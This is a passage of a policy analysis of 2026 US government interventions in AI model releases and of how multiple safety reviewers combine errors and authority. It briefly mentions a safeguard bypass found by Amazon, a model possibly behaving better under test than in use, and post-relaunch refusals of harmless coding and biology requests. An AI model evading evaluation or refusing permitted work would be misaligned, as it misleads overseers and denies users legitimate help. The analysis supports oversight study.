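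Anthropic negotiated to restore access and did not sue. On 18 June, four House members wrote to Lutnick to ask about the directive's legal basis. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked who had evaluated the model, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, who could restore access and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. The members had no power to lift the controls themselves.

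#### How access returned

Lutnick reopened Mythos 5 to trusted partners on 26 June, two weeks after the directive. Access extended to the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Axios. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access the next day.

The directive changed the product as well as delaying it, because Anthropic trained a new classifier before the relaunch. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a July review of the dispute, reports that in the days after the relaunch, users complained of more restrictions on coding and of refusals to answer basic biology questions.

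Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for government testing. Lutnick wrote, when he announced the end of the controls, that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No American statute requires government approval for a model's release, but Fable 5 had needed something close to it for 18 days.

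#### What CAISI's tests contributed

The Commerce Department both issued the directive and houses CAISI, yet CAISI's part in the case is hard to establish.

Anthropic says it worked with "the US government" before the launch but does not specify which agency tested the safeguards. If CAISI took part, either its tests missed the bypass that Amazon found or CAISI did not consider the bypass a reason to hold the model back.

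The clearest official account of the directive came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's export-control bureau. He told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said another part of the department handled it and named CAISI. He also said that letters of this kind, unlike export licences, don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. CAISI's assessment may therefore have been the main technical check on the decision, but no such assessment appears to be public. It is unclear from Kessler's answer whether CAISI recommended the directive or had finished its work when Lutnick signed the letter.

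CAISI's role in the models' return is clearer. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, their assessment supported the decision to lift the controls. It also makes the original directive harder to understand, because it covered the safeguards Fable 5 had on 12 June. Strong safeguards can still have a gap that justifies a temporary stop, and Lutnick may have given more weight to the danger of foreign spies than to the quality of the classifiers. Only CAISI's own findings could settle this, and officials had reportedly told it in June to stop publishing them.

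Within hours, an in-house tester can warn the person who has the power to stop a release. But unless the tester publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell whether those findings led to the decision or merely supported one the secretary had already made.

### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but held back its full public launch. Sol was the most capable of the family's three models. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it then limited access to a small group of vetted partners and gave officials the partners' details, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. OpenAI did not name the partners publicly.

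OpenAI made this decision without a legal order and before the August framework for voluntary reviews existed. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* says the government mandated the preview, but OpenAI says it accepted a request. The company said it was taking a "short-term step" because this was the strongest path to wider availability in the following weeks.

The company said that this kind of government access should not become the permanent standard, because it would keep useful tools from developers, businesses, security professionals and international partners. Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government "picking the customers". His complaint suggests that he saw little difference between giving officials the partners' names and letting officials choose the partners, or feared that there would soon be little difference.

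*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely in July but doesn't give the day, so the restriction lasted between five days and five weeks. The government published no finding explaining why GPT-5.6 needed a limited release or why it was safe to lift the restriction.

Two weeks before OpenAI agreed to the request, its main competitor had lost its best models after refusing a similar one. OpenAI has not said that the directive influenced its decision, but it almost certainly knew about it. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the order's procedure. An official with a credible power to stop a release can therefore influence launches without issuing an order.

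### The request to test in America before Britain

In September the US government intervened in the testing of new models without trying to delay their release. The first sign came when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without letting AISI test it beforehand. Financial Times sources said the decision caused concern within the British government and AISI (cited in Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

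On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* repeats the report and adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Neither company responded to ITPro's request for confirmation.

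A senior American official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". AISI had tested Fable 5 in the weeks before its June launch, so either the policy was newer than that or American testers had gone first and no one had mentioned it. The policy did not exclude AISI entirely, since De Zoete's letter confirms that AISI tested another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release.

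The request formally concerned only the order of testing, but a developer that finishes its American tests shortly before launch leaves AISI no time to test before release. The government cited no law, and AISI's access depends on developers' consent, so neither AISI nor British ministers had anything to appeal. They could only try to persuade Washington or the companies.

AISI did not test the September models before their release, so the companies lost a second opinion. Anthropic had reported progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by only one outside tester, AISI. American testers might have found a similar weakness in the September models, but if they missed one, someone else was less likely to catch it.

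On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. Reuters could not get a comment from President Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic for its article in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If the report is right, developers may share models with AISI but don't have to. Anthropic could decline again, as it did with Mythos 5.1, without any request from Washington.

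### Comparing the four cases

American officials influenced more of these releases than they had legal power to stop. They used a legal power only against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That case is the best evidence about real authority, because Anthropic refused a request and the government overrode the refusal within about a day. GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence, since OpenAI might have accepted a short preview without pressure. The Mythos Preview expansion is weaker still, because nobody outside the talks knows how long Anthropic would have taken if the White House had not objected.

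The cases cannot show how often the government intervenes. They became public because someone objected, leaked information or announced a delay, which would not happen if a model passed quietly or a company shelved it after a private warning. They also cannot show whether intervention made releases safer, because no one can observe what attackers would have done with Fable 5 if the 18 days of controls had not been imposed.

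The four decisions involve only two developers, one of which was already in a dispute with the administration. A different president might use the same export-control power less readily, or against different companies. All the models ran on companies' own servers and the main concern was cybersecurity, so the decisions provide little evidence about downloadable models or biological risks. Because no court ruled on the directive, it is unclear whether a company that sued could have kept its model available.

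The table's last row separates official documents and testimony from company statements and anonymous sources.

| Question | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | AISI access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | AISI had access in April; the White House cited no test | US government, AISI, private groups and Anthropic before launch; CAISI again before the controls ended | Government saw the models' capabilities; testers not named | US authorities first; AISI excluded from some models |
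| Who advised or objected? | White House officials | Amazon warned officials; Kessler pointed to CAISI for the risk assessment | Government officials | Office of the National Cyber Director |
| Who decided? | Anthropic | Anthropic on the launch; Lutnick on the controls | OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Legal basis for intervening | None cited | Export-control law | None cited | None cited |
| Government's reasons | National security and computing capacity | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | No finding published | The developers are American |
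| How long? | 34 days from the public objection to the expansion | 18 days of controls | Five days to five weeks | About three weeks, from the September launches to the reported reversal |
| Who could appeal? | Nobody; there was no order | Anthropic, to the department or on narrow grounds in court; a customer also sued | Nobody; there was no order | Nobody; there was no order |
| What the account rests on | Company statements for the release and expansion; anonymous officials for the objection | Official letters and testimony for the controls; company statements for the tests; anonymous sources for the talks before the directive | Company statements | Official letter for Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra; anonymous sources for the request; one newspaper's report for the reversal |

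## Calculating what another reviewer adds

The disputes of 2026 do not settle whether an extra reviewer makes releases safer, but we can calculate what would have to be true for one to help.

### The case for duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument for overlapping public bodies in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He opens with an emergency landing he lived through, in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate for a rudder problem. Landau credits such duplication for the reliability of airliners. Administrative reformers of the time saw duplication between agencies as waste and wanted to remove it. In passages quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Landau replies that adding units one at a time rapidly reduces the chance of failure, often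 at a manageable cost.

The mathematics came from John von Neumann, who in the 1950s wanted to build a dependable computer from unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several machines and accepting the majority's answer (Downer, 2009, *When Failure is an Option*). Engineers later used a similar idea to calculate the reliability of backups. If a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, two such parts that fail independently have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing in that period.

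This calculation counts only failures to object to an unsafe model. Reviewers can also fail by objecting to a safe one, so a theory of oversight needs two error rates. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extended Landau's theory to both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the shuttle.

### Three reviewers and two kinds of error

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz built the standard model of approval structures. Their *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) assumes that people sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones, and shows that an organisation's structure affects how these mistakes combine. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, while in a "polyarchy" one approval from anyone is enough. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) adds committees, which accept a project if at least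 *k* of their *n* members approve.

For AI models, the wrong-release rate is the probability that a dangerous model is released, and the wrong-block rate is the probability that the reviewers hold back a model that was safe enough. A wrong-release rate of 0.2 means that one dangerous model in five is released. The share of released models that are dangerous is a different number, because it also depends on how common dangerous models are.

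Suppose a reviewer spots a dangerous model with probability 0.8 and wrongly objects to a safe one with probability 0.1. If this reviewer decides alone, the wrong-release rate is 0.2 and the wrong-block rate is 0.1.

Suppose that three such reviewers each hold a veto and judge independently, so that one reviewer's mistake makes another's no more likely. A dangerous model is released only if all three miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The probability that all three approve a safe model is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the wrong-block rate rises to 0.271.

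Each extra veto is another chance to stop a dangerous model, but it also makes a safe model less likely to be released, because every reviewer has to approve it. Acquisition Talk gives an extreme example of how small failure rates compound: a process with 100 steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds only 36.6% of the time.

If two of the three reviewers must object to block a release, a dangerous model is released when all three miss the danger (0.008) or exactly two do (3 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.096), for a total probability of 0.104. The reviewers block a safe model when exactly two object wrongly (0.027) or all three do (0.001), for a total of 0.028. Both error probabilities are lower than with a single reviewer, but one reviewer can no longer block a release alone.

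| Rule for blocking a release | Wrong-release rate | Wrong-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Any one of three can block | 0.008 | 0.271 |
| Two of three must object | 0.104 | 0.028 |
| All three must object | 0.488 | 0.001 |
| Two of five must object | 0.007 | 0.081 |

Requiring four approvals out of five, as in the last row, produces fewer errors of both kinds than requiring all three out of three. This fits Sah and Stiglitz's finding that the best number of required approvals rises as a committee grows, but by less than the number of new members. Adding reviewers can therefore reduce both errors if the voting rule also changes, but giving each new reviewer a veto always increases wrong blocks.

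Reviewing in sequence also takes longer. If each review takes 30 days, three reviewers working simultaneously finish in 30 days, while a safe model that passes all three in sequence takes 90. Sequential review saves some work, because later reviewers never see a model that an earlier one rejected. On average, a dangerous model would get 1.24 reviews and a safe one 2.71, instead of three.

#### Reviewers who can only advise

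A reviewer that cannot block a release changes the error rates only if someone acts on its advice. Suppose one reviewer holds a veto and a second, equally skilled, can only advise. If the veto holder ignores the adviser, the wrong-release rate stays at 0.2 and the wrong-block rate at 0.1. If the veto holder adopts the adviser's objections half the time, the wrong-release rate falls to 0.12 and the wrong-block rate rises to 0.145. If the veto holder always adopts them, the rates are 0.04 and 0.19, the same as with two vetoes. The White House Accord's auditors, like the second reviewer, can only advise.

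Voting power indices measure how often a member's vote can change an outcome, but a body could score high and still be wrong most of the time.

### When reviewers share evidence

The figure of 0.008 depends heavily on the reviewers judging independently. Suppose that in a quarter of cases all three rely on the same evidence and reach the same verdict, which is wrong as often as a single reviewer's would be. In the other three quarters they judge independently. Under the veto rule, the wrong-release rate becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.008 = 0.056, seven times as high. The wrong-block rate falls a little, to 0.228, because the reviewers' false alarms coincide more often.

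Adding reviewers cannot bring the rate of wrong releases below 0.05 in this example, because the shared verdicts produce errors at that rate. Ten veto holders would still let through about 5% of dangerous models and block more than half of the safe ones.

Downer describes several accidents in which backups failed together. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean because it flew through volcanic ash. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance computer shut down after producing a number too large for it to handle. Control passed to an identical backup, which shut down for the same reason a few milliseconds later. On a Lockheed L-1011, several engines failed in one flight because the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on all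 three without seals.

The L-1011 case is the closest parallel to review that relies on a developer's own tests. At Anthropic, everyone from the Responsible Scaling Officer to the outside reviewers examines the same Risk Report. If the company's tests never try the method an attacker would use, or the model behaves better under test than in use, all the reviewers read the same reassuring result. They may still interpret it differently and reach different verdicts. The EU's AI Office usually starts with the developer's documents too, and Chinese regulators receive the results of tests the company ran itself.

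Engineers try to keep backups from failing together by building them in different ways, an approach called "design diversity". Aircraft, for example, sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. A comparable set of AI reviewers might include one that attacks the model, one that studies its internal workings and one that interviews staff. According to Downer, experiments suggest that diverse backups are safer than identical ones, but less safe than they would be if their failures were independent. Teams with similar professional backgrounds tend to produce similar designs, and evaluators in a small field may likewise have similar ideas about which dangers to look for.

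The Fable 5 dispute offers some evidence that a reviewer in a different position can help. Amazon's researchers found the bypass after others had tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours. The researchers found it by testing the model themselves rather than by reading Anthropic's results.

Reviewers can also fail together without sharing any evidence, because some dangers are harder to find. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats the detection rate as varying with the severity of the danger being tested for. Suppose half of dangerous models have an obvious flaw, which each reviewer spots 95% of the time, and half have a subtle one, which each spots 50% of the time. The average detection rate is 72.5%, and applying it to every model would give a wrong-release rate of 0.021 for three veto holders. The true rate is 0.063, three times as high, because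 all three tend to miss the same subtle flaws.

### When reviewers leave work to each other

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, examined plans to add guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and warned that more guards could produce less security. One reason is social shirking, in which guards, unlike engines with backups, do less because others are on duty.

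In the AI example, three veto holders who each spot a danger with probability *s* will all miss it with probability (1 − *s*)³. This is higher than the diligent single reviewer's 0.2 when *s* is below about 0.415, so three people who each catch 41% of dangerous models protect the public slightly less than one person who catches 80%. If each of the three also objects wrongly as often as before, together they block 27% of safe models.

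*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows that the effect of adding guards depends heavily on how shirking is modelled. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards achieve nothing. Bunn found it more plausible that each added guard lowers effectiveness by 15% of its current level, in which case it falls much more slowly. The table applies both assumptions to AI reviewers who would each spot 80% of dangerous models when working alone, judge independently, and can each veto a release.

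| Number of veto holders | Wrong-release rate at full effort | Each addition costs everyone 15 percentage points | Each addition costs everyone 15% of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.123 | 0.102 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.328 | 0.067 |

With a loss of 15 percentage points, two reviewers are best, and five are worse than one. With a loss of 15%, three or four are well worth having, but a fifth only causes more releases to be wrongly blocked. Bunn notes that no public data showed how strong the effect was, even for nuclear guards.

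*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) derives the loss of effort from incentives instead of assuming it. In its model, each person chooses a miss rate *q*, weighing the effort of lowering it against a punishment that everyone suffers if the whole team misses an error. Adding a member would make a team failure less likely if effort stayed the same, so each member puts in less effort. Whether the team then misses more errors depends on how the effort required rises as *q* falls.

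In one special case, reaching a miss rate of *q* takes effort equal to −*c* ln *q*, where *c* is a constant, so every halving of the miss rate takes the same effort. A reviewer who would choose a miss rate of 0.2 when working alone then chooses 0.585 as one of three, and the team's combined miss rate is still 0.2. Each reviewer's reduced effort exactly cancels the benefit of the extra people, and each spots 41.5% of dangers, the break-even figure above. Extra reviewers help only if each further halving takes more effort than the last. That seems plausible for AI testing, where the subtle flaws probably take the most work to find, but Cheng's model doesn't specify whether it is true.

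The value of adding a reviewer also depends on the reviewers' aims. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political leader deciding how many agencies to assign to a task when the agencies may have aims of their own. Duplication can help the leader if the agencies' aims differ from the leader's. It helps less if even one agency roughly shares the leader's aims, and several agencies can then do worse than one because they leave work to each other. A legislature that already had one strict, well-funded tester would therefore have less reason to add others than a legislature whose only tester was close to the industry.

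Sharing information can also lead overseers to investigate less. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models several legislative overseers who can each pay to investigate an agency, with whatever one learns reaching the rest. At some levels of cost, they investigate less than would be best for them as a group, because each hopes another will pay. If AISI expected to see CAISI's full results, it would have less reason to spend money on its own tests.

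Adding reviewers can sometimes make them try harder. Bunn reports that guards at some American plants expected to run away from an attack because they felt hopelessly outnumbered, and reasons that a larger force might stand and fight. Similarly, an evaluator who fears losing access to a company might object more readily if others were likely to object too. But an evaluator might also relax because several bodies would share the blame for a mistake. Researchers have studied this possibility in experiments.

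Reviewers can also create risks. Downer imagines an aircraft that needs only one working engine, where each engine has a one in ten chance of failing and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. The chance of disaster is 2.8% with two engines but 3.9% with four, because more engines could explode. Each outside reviewer with a copy of a model's weights, or with details of how to get past its safeguards, similarly gives thieves another target.

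### Choosing a rule from the costs of the two errors

The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and on how much worse a wrong release is than a wrong block. If a fraction *p* of models is dangerous, the expected cost per model is:

*p* × (cost of a wrong release) × (wrong-release rate) + (1 − *p*) × (cost of a wrong block) × (wrong-block rate)

Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, so that 1,000 models include 50 dangerous ones, and the same three diligent, independent reviewers judge them all. If at least two must object to block a model, they release about 5.2 dangerous models and block 27 safe ones. If each has a veto, they release 0.4 dangerous models and block 257 safe ones. The veto rule therefore prevents 4.8 wrong releases but adds about 231 wrong blocks, or about 48 for each release prevented. The veto rule is better if a wrong release does more than about 48 times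 as much harm as a wrong block.

Requiring two objections is best when the ratio is between about 1.3 and 48. Above roughly 1,730, even the veto rule lets through too many dangerous models, and it would be better to hold back every model without reviewing it. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, the veto rule would be worthwhile only at ratios above about 250. This matches Sah and Stiglitz's general result that a committee should require more approvals when more of the projects it sees are bad.

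The ratio can differ between releases. Since nobody can recall published weights, releasing them wrongly will usually do more harm than wrongly releasing a model hosted on the company's own servers. The same three reviewers might reasonably each have a veto over publishing weights but need two objections to stop a hosted release.

If shared evidence leads the reviewers to the same verdict in a quarter of cases, the voting rule makes no difference in those cases, so the ratio at which requiring two objections and allowing a single veto break even stays at 48. But the ratio above which it is better to hold back every model falls from about 1,730 to 262. Correlation between reviewers is therefore a reason to rely less on review altogether when a mistake would be catastrophic.

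### The missing numbers

To use these formulas for a real release, a decision-maker would need each reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates for a given kind of danger, and the share of models that are dangerous. They would also need to know how often reviewers make the same mistakes, how much effort changes when another body joins, and how much harm a missed danger or a false alarm does. None of these figures appears in the public record of the 2026 release disputes. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* doesn't supply them either, because it derives its model from first principles rather than test records.

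How bad each kind of error would be is partly a political judgement, as Bunn says of the size of attack that nuclear sites must be able to defeat. Wrong blocks are especially hard to count, because no one sees whether a model that was never released would have been harmless.

Reviewers' error rates would be easier to measure. American nuclear sites stage mock attacks to test their guards, and Bunn proposed using the results to learn how the size of a guard force affects its performance. In an AI equivalent, organisers would give several reviewers a mixture of harmless models and models with planted dangers, without telling them which were which. The organisers could vary the number of reviewers and whether reviewers see the developer's results, then count the mistakes.

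Downer warns that two very reliable parts fail together so rarely that engineers can hardly ever observe it in a laboratory. Joint failures are easier to observe among reviewers who each miss one danger in five. In a trial with 50 planted dangers, an average of 0.4 would get past all three reviewers if they were independent, and 2.8 if they shared a quarter of their verdicts. The trial could still make reviewers look better than they are, because people try harder when they know they are being tested, and planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

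## Measuring whether a reform moves authority

The calculations above hold each reviewer's powers fixed. Reforms can change those powers, but the announcement of a reform is a poor guide to its effect. A government can rename an agency without changing its work, or take away most of its influence while leaving its legal powers intact. Comparing the arrangements before and after a reform, for one kind of decision at a time, shows what the reform did.

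### A before-and-after comparison

1. Choose a decision, such as the public release of a model that runs on its developer's servers, and two dates: one before the reform and one late enough for the reform to have taken effect.
2. List every body with a part in that decision on the first date, and its powers: to advise, see the model, set conditions, delay, veto or recall.
3. Make the same list for the second date, using legal texts and contracts rather than press releases.
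4. Compare each body's formal authority, its information, its money and staff, and the decisions it actually changed.
5. Wherever one body gained, look for another that lost.

The answer at the last step depends on which power is measured. A new veto does not change the existing bodies' power to block a release, but it reduces their power to make one happen.

### Blocking a release and bringing one about

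The sociologist James Coleman proposed separate measures of these two powers in 1971. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, explains how they work. List every possible combination of yes and no votes, of which there are 2^n if *n* bodies vote. Let *w* be the number of combinations that lead to action, which here means releasing a model. Let *h* be the number of those in which a particular body's yes is essential, so that the release would fail if that body alone switched to no. Then:

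- the body's **power to prevent action** is *h*/*w*, the share of successful combinations that it could defeat by switching its vote;
- its **power to initiate action** is *h*/(2^n − *w*), the share of unsuccessful combinations that it could turn into a release by switching its vote.

When every body must consent, the only combination that leads to a release is the one in which all say yes. Every yes in it is essential, so *h* and *w* are both 1. Each body's power to prevent is therefore 1, however many bodies there are, and its power to initiate is 1/(2^n − 1).

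When two bodies must both approve a release, three combinations of votes block it: both refuse, only the first approves, or only the second approves. The first body can change the outcome by switching its own vote only when the second has approved, so its power to initiate is 1/3. With three bodies, seven combinations block the release and each body can change the outcome in one of them, so the figure falls to 1/7. Adding a third veto holder therefore leaves the first two bodies' power to block a release unchanged but reduces their power to initiate one by more than half.

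A developer loses the most power when the first outside body gains a veto. While the developer decides alone, its power to initiate and its power to prevent are both 1. When a licensing body must also approve, the developer's power to initiate falls to 1/3, and a second licensing body lowers it to 1/7. The developer's power to prevent stays at 1 because it can always withhold its own model.

In December 2014, for example, the Greek parliament needed 180 of its 300 votes to elect a president, so 121 members could block a candidate but could not elect one. The opposition defeated the government's candidate, which forced an early general election. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (Koki and Leonardos, 2018) applies Coleman's measures to the vote and concludes that the rule inflated the opposition's power to block.

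Coleman also measured a whole group's power to act as the share of all possible combinations of members' yes and no votes that lead to action (*w*/2^n). Coleman (1968) found in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* that the UN Security Council's rules nearly immobilised it from the start, and that enlarging it lowered its power to act further.

#### An index that always shows redistribution

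The Shapley-Shubik index measures power differently. It is based on every possible order in which the bodies could declare their support for a release, one at a time. A body's score is the share of those orders in which its support completes the group needed for a release. *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, a 2026 review, calls the index the canonical measure of voting power in the branch of game theory that studies coalitions.

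Exactly one body completes the group in each order, so the scores add up to 1. If a reform gives a new body a score above zero, the existing bodies' scores must fall by the same total. The index therefore shows a redistribution of authority even when each existing body can still block everything it could before.

| Rule for a release | Each voter's power to prevent | Each voter's power to initiate | Each voter's Shapley-Shubik score | Group's power to act |
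|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body decides, others advise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two bodies must both approve | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Three bodies must all approve | 1 | 1/7 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| Any two of three must approve | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The index gives each of three bodies a score of 1/3 whether a release needs approval from all three or only two. But if two bodies each held a veto, and a reform added a third body and required approval from any two, each original body's power to prevent a release would halve and its power to initiate one would rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

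Coleman objected that the index treats voting as bargaining over a fixed prize. As Leech explains, Coleman thought most collective decisions were about whether to take an action whose consequences nobody can divide up. A release decision is closer to that than to bargaining over a prize. The index might suit officials bargaining over a limited number of places on a trusted-partner list.

Coleman's measures treat every combination of votes as equally likely. Leech defends this assumption as describing members' right to vote either way, not how they behave. In practice, some combinations are more likely than others, because a developer that proposes a release has usually decided in favour of it. The measures therefore describe the voting rules and cannot predict how often models are released.

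### Authority that comes from information

Coleman's measures also give an adviser zero on both counts, because the result of any combination of votes is the same with or without the adviser. But a minister who always follows the testers' advice has left the decision to them. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) explains when this happens. In its model, a superior has the right to decide and a subordinate looks for a good course of action. Either may or may not learn which options are good. If the superior learns this, she chooses for herself. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's recommendation, because she might pick something worse on her own.

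If the superior becomes informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the superior decides a share *E* of cases and the subordinate effectively decides a share (1 − *E*)*e*. If a minister understands the evidence on 20% of models and the ministry's testers understand it on 90%, the testers effectively decide 72% of cases, the minister decides 20%, and neither knows enough in the other 8%. If the minister hired personal advisers and came to understand 70% of models, the testers' share would drop to 27%, with no change in their legal powers.

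Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates investigate less when their superior intervenes more, so the testers might also put in less effort. If the testers understood only 60% of models, neither side would know enough in 12% of cases, which is more than before the minister hired anyone.

The better-informed party doesn't always gain real authority. Its superior may learn enough to overrule it, or may distrust its aims too much to follow its advice. Aghion and Tirole's result also assumes that an uninformed superior would rather accept the recommendation than do nothing. An official who thinks a bad release could be catastrophic may prefer to refuse any model they can't assess. The developer may then know far more about its model than the official does and still have no real authority over the release until it shares convincing evidence.

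A subordinate benefits when a decision is urgent, because a superior with little time makes only a brief check before accepting a proposal. The subordinate also benefits when the superior has too many decisions to supervise. Answering to several superiors can help or hurt, because the subordinate may play them off against each other, but each may also have a veto.

To measure real authority, Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. The count needs correcting for self-censorship, because testers who know that a minister will ignore them may stop recommending delays. If the minister never overrules the testers, they may be making the decisions themselves, or they may have stopped objecting. Other signs of real authority are whose interests the decisions serve and whom people in the organisation try to win over.

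### CAISI and the security agencies

The American changes of 2025 and 2026 suit this comparison well, because they left most legal powers alone while influence visibly shifted.

#### From renaming to new agreements

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its main work was still testing models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. NIST (2025), the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced that CAISI would be industry's primary point of contact. In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to lead assessments of models related to national security. The renaming changed CAISI's stated purpose more than its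 powers, and the plan, if anything, raised its standing.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the job. MeriTalk reported that Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, replaced him.

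CAISI's access to models then widened in May, when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements. That month the White House had CAISI take down its announcement of the three new agreements, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times.

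#### The June order and the halt to publication

President Trump's June order gave the NSA's director the job of deciding which models count as "covered" and left the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, with only a right to be consulted. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. A national-security memo from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order assigned work CAISI was already doing to a new group.

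The halt left CAISI able to examine the models but took away public warnings, its main way of affecting a release without an official's help. Customers, legislators and other researchers can press a developer to respond to a published warning, but if CAISI warns only other officials, its influence depends on whether they act.

The Fable 5 suspension showed how little influence an informed tester can have. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that these evaluations had little effect. It describes a contest among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, however, told Congress that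 the risk analysis came from CAISI. Both accounts could be true if officials wanted CAISI's analysis to support a decision that others had urged on them.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, CAISI had information, but its superiors had other sources, including Amazon, which had reported the bypass to them. Urgency probably helped whoever brought them a proposal first.

#### New leaders and a task force

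Axios reported that Fall resigned on 20 July, three months into the job. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and the Commerce Department promised a permanent director within weeks (Quartz, 2026). In September Raman was still running both organisations (American National Standards Institute, 2026).

On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and it reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Intelligence agencies were already seeking a larger role in evaluating models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On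 AI*. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies in charge of the June order's review, is not part of the task force.

The force has 120 days to report on AI risks and make recommendations. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter covers whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. A recommendation would not create that requirement, and no reported part of the charter lets the force stop a release.

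By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it still had no permanent head or public reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. According to the AP article, published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

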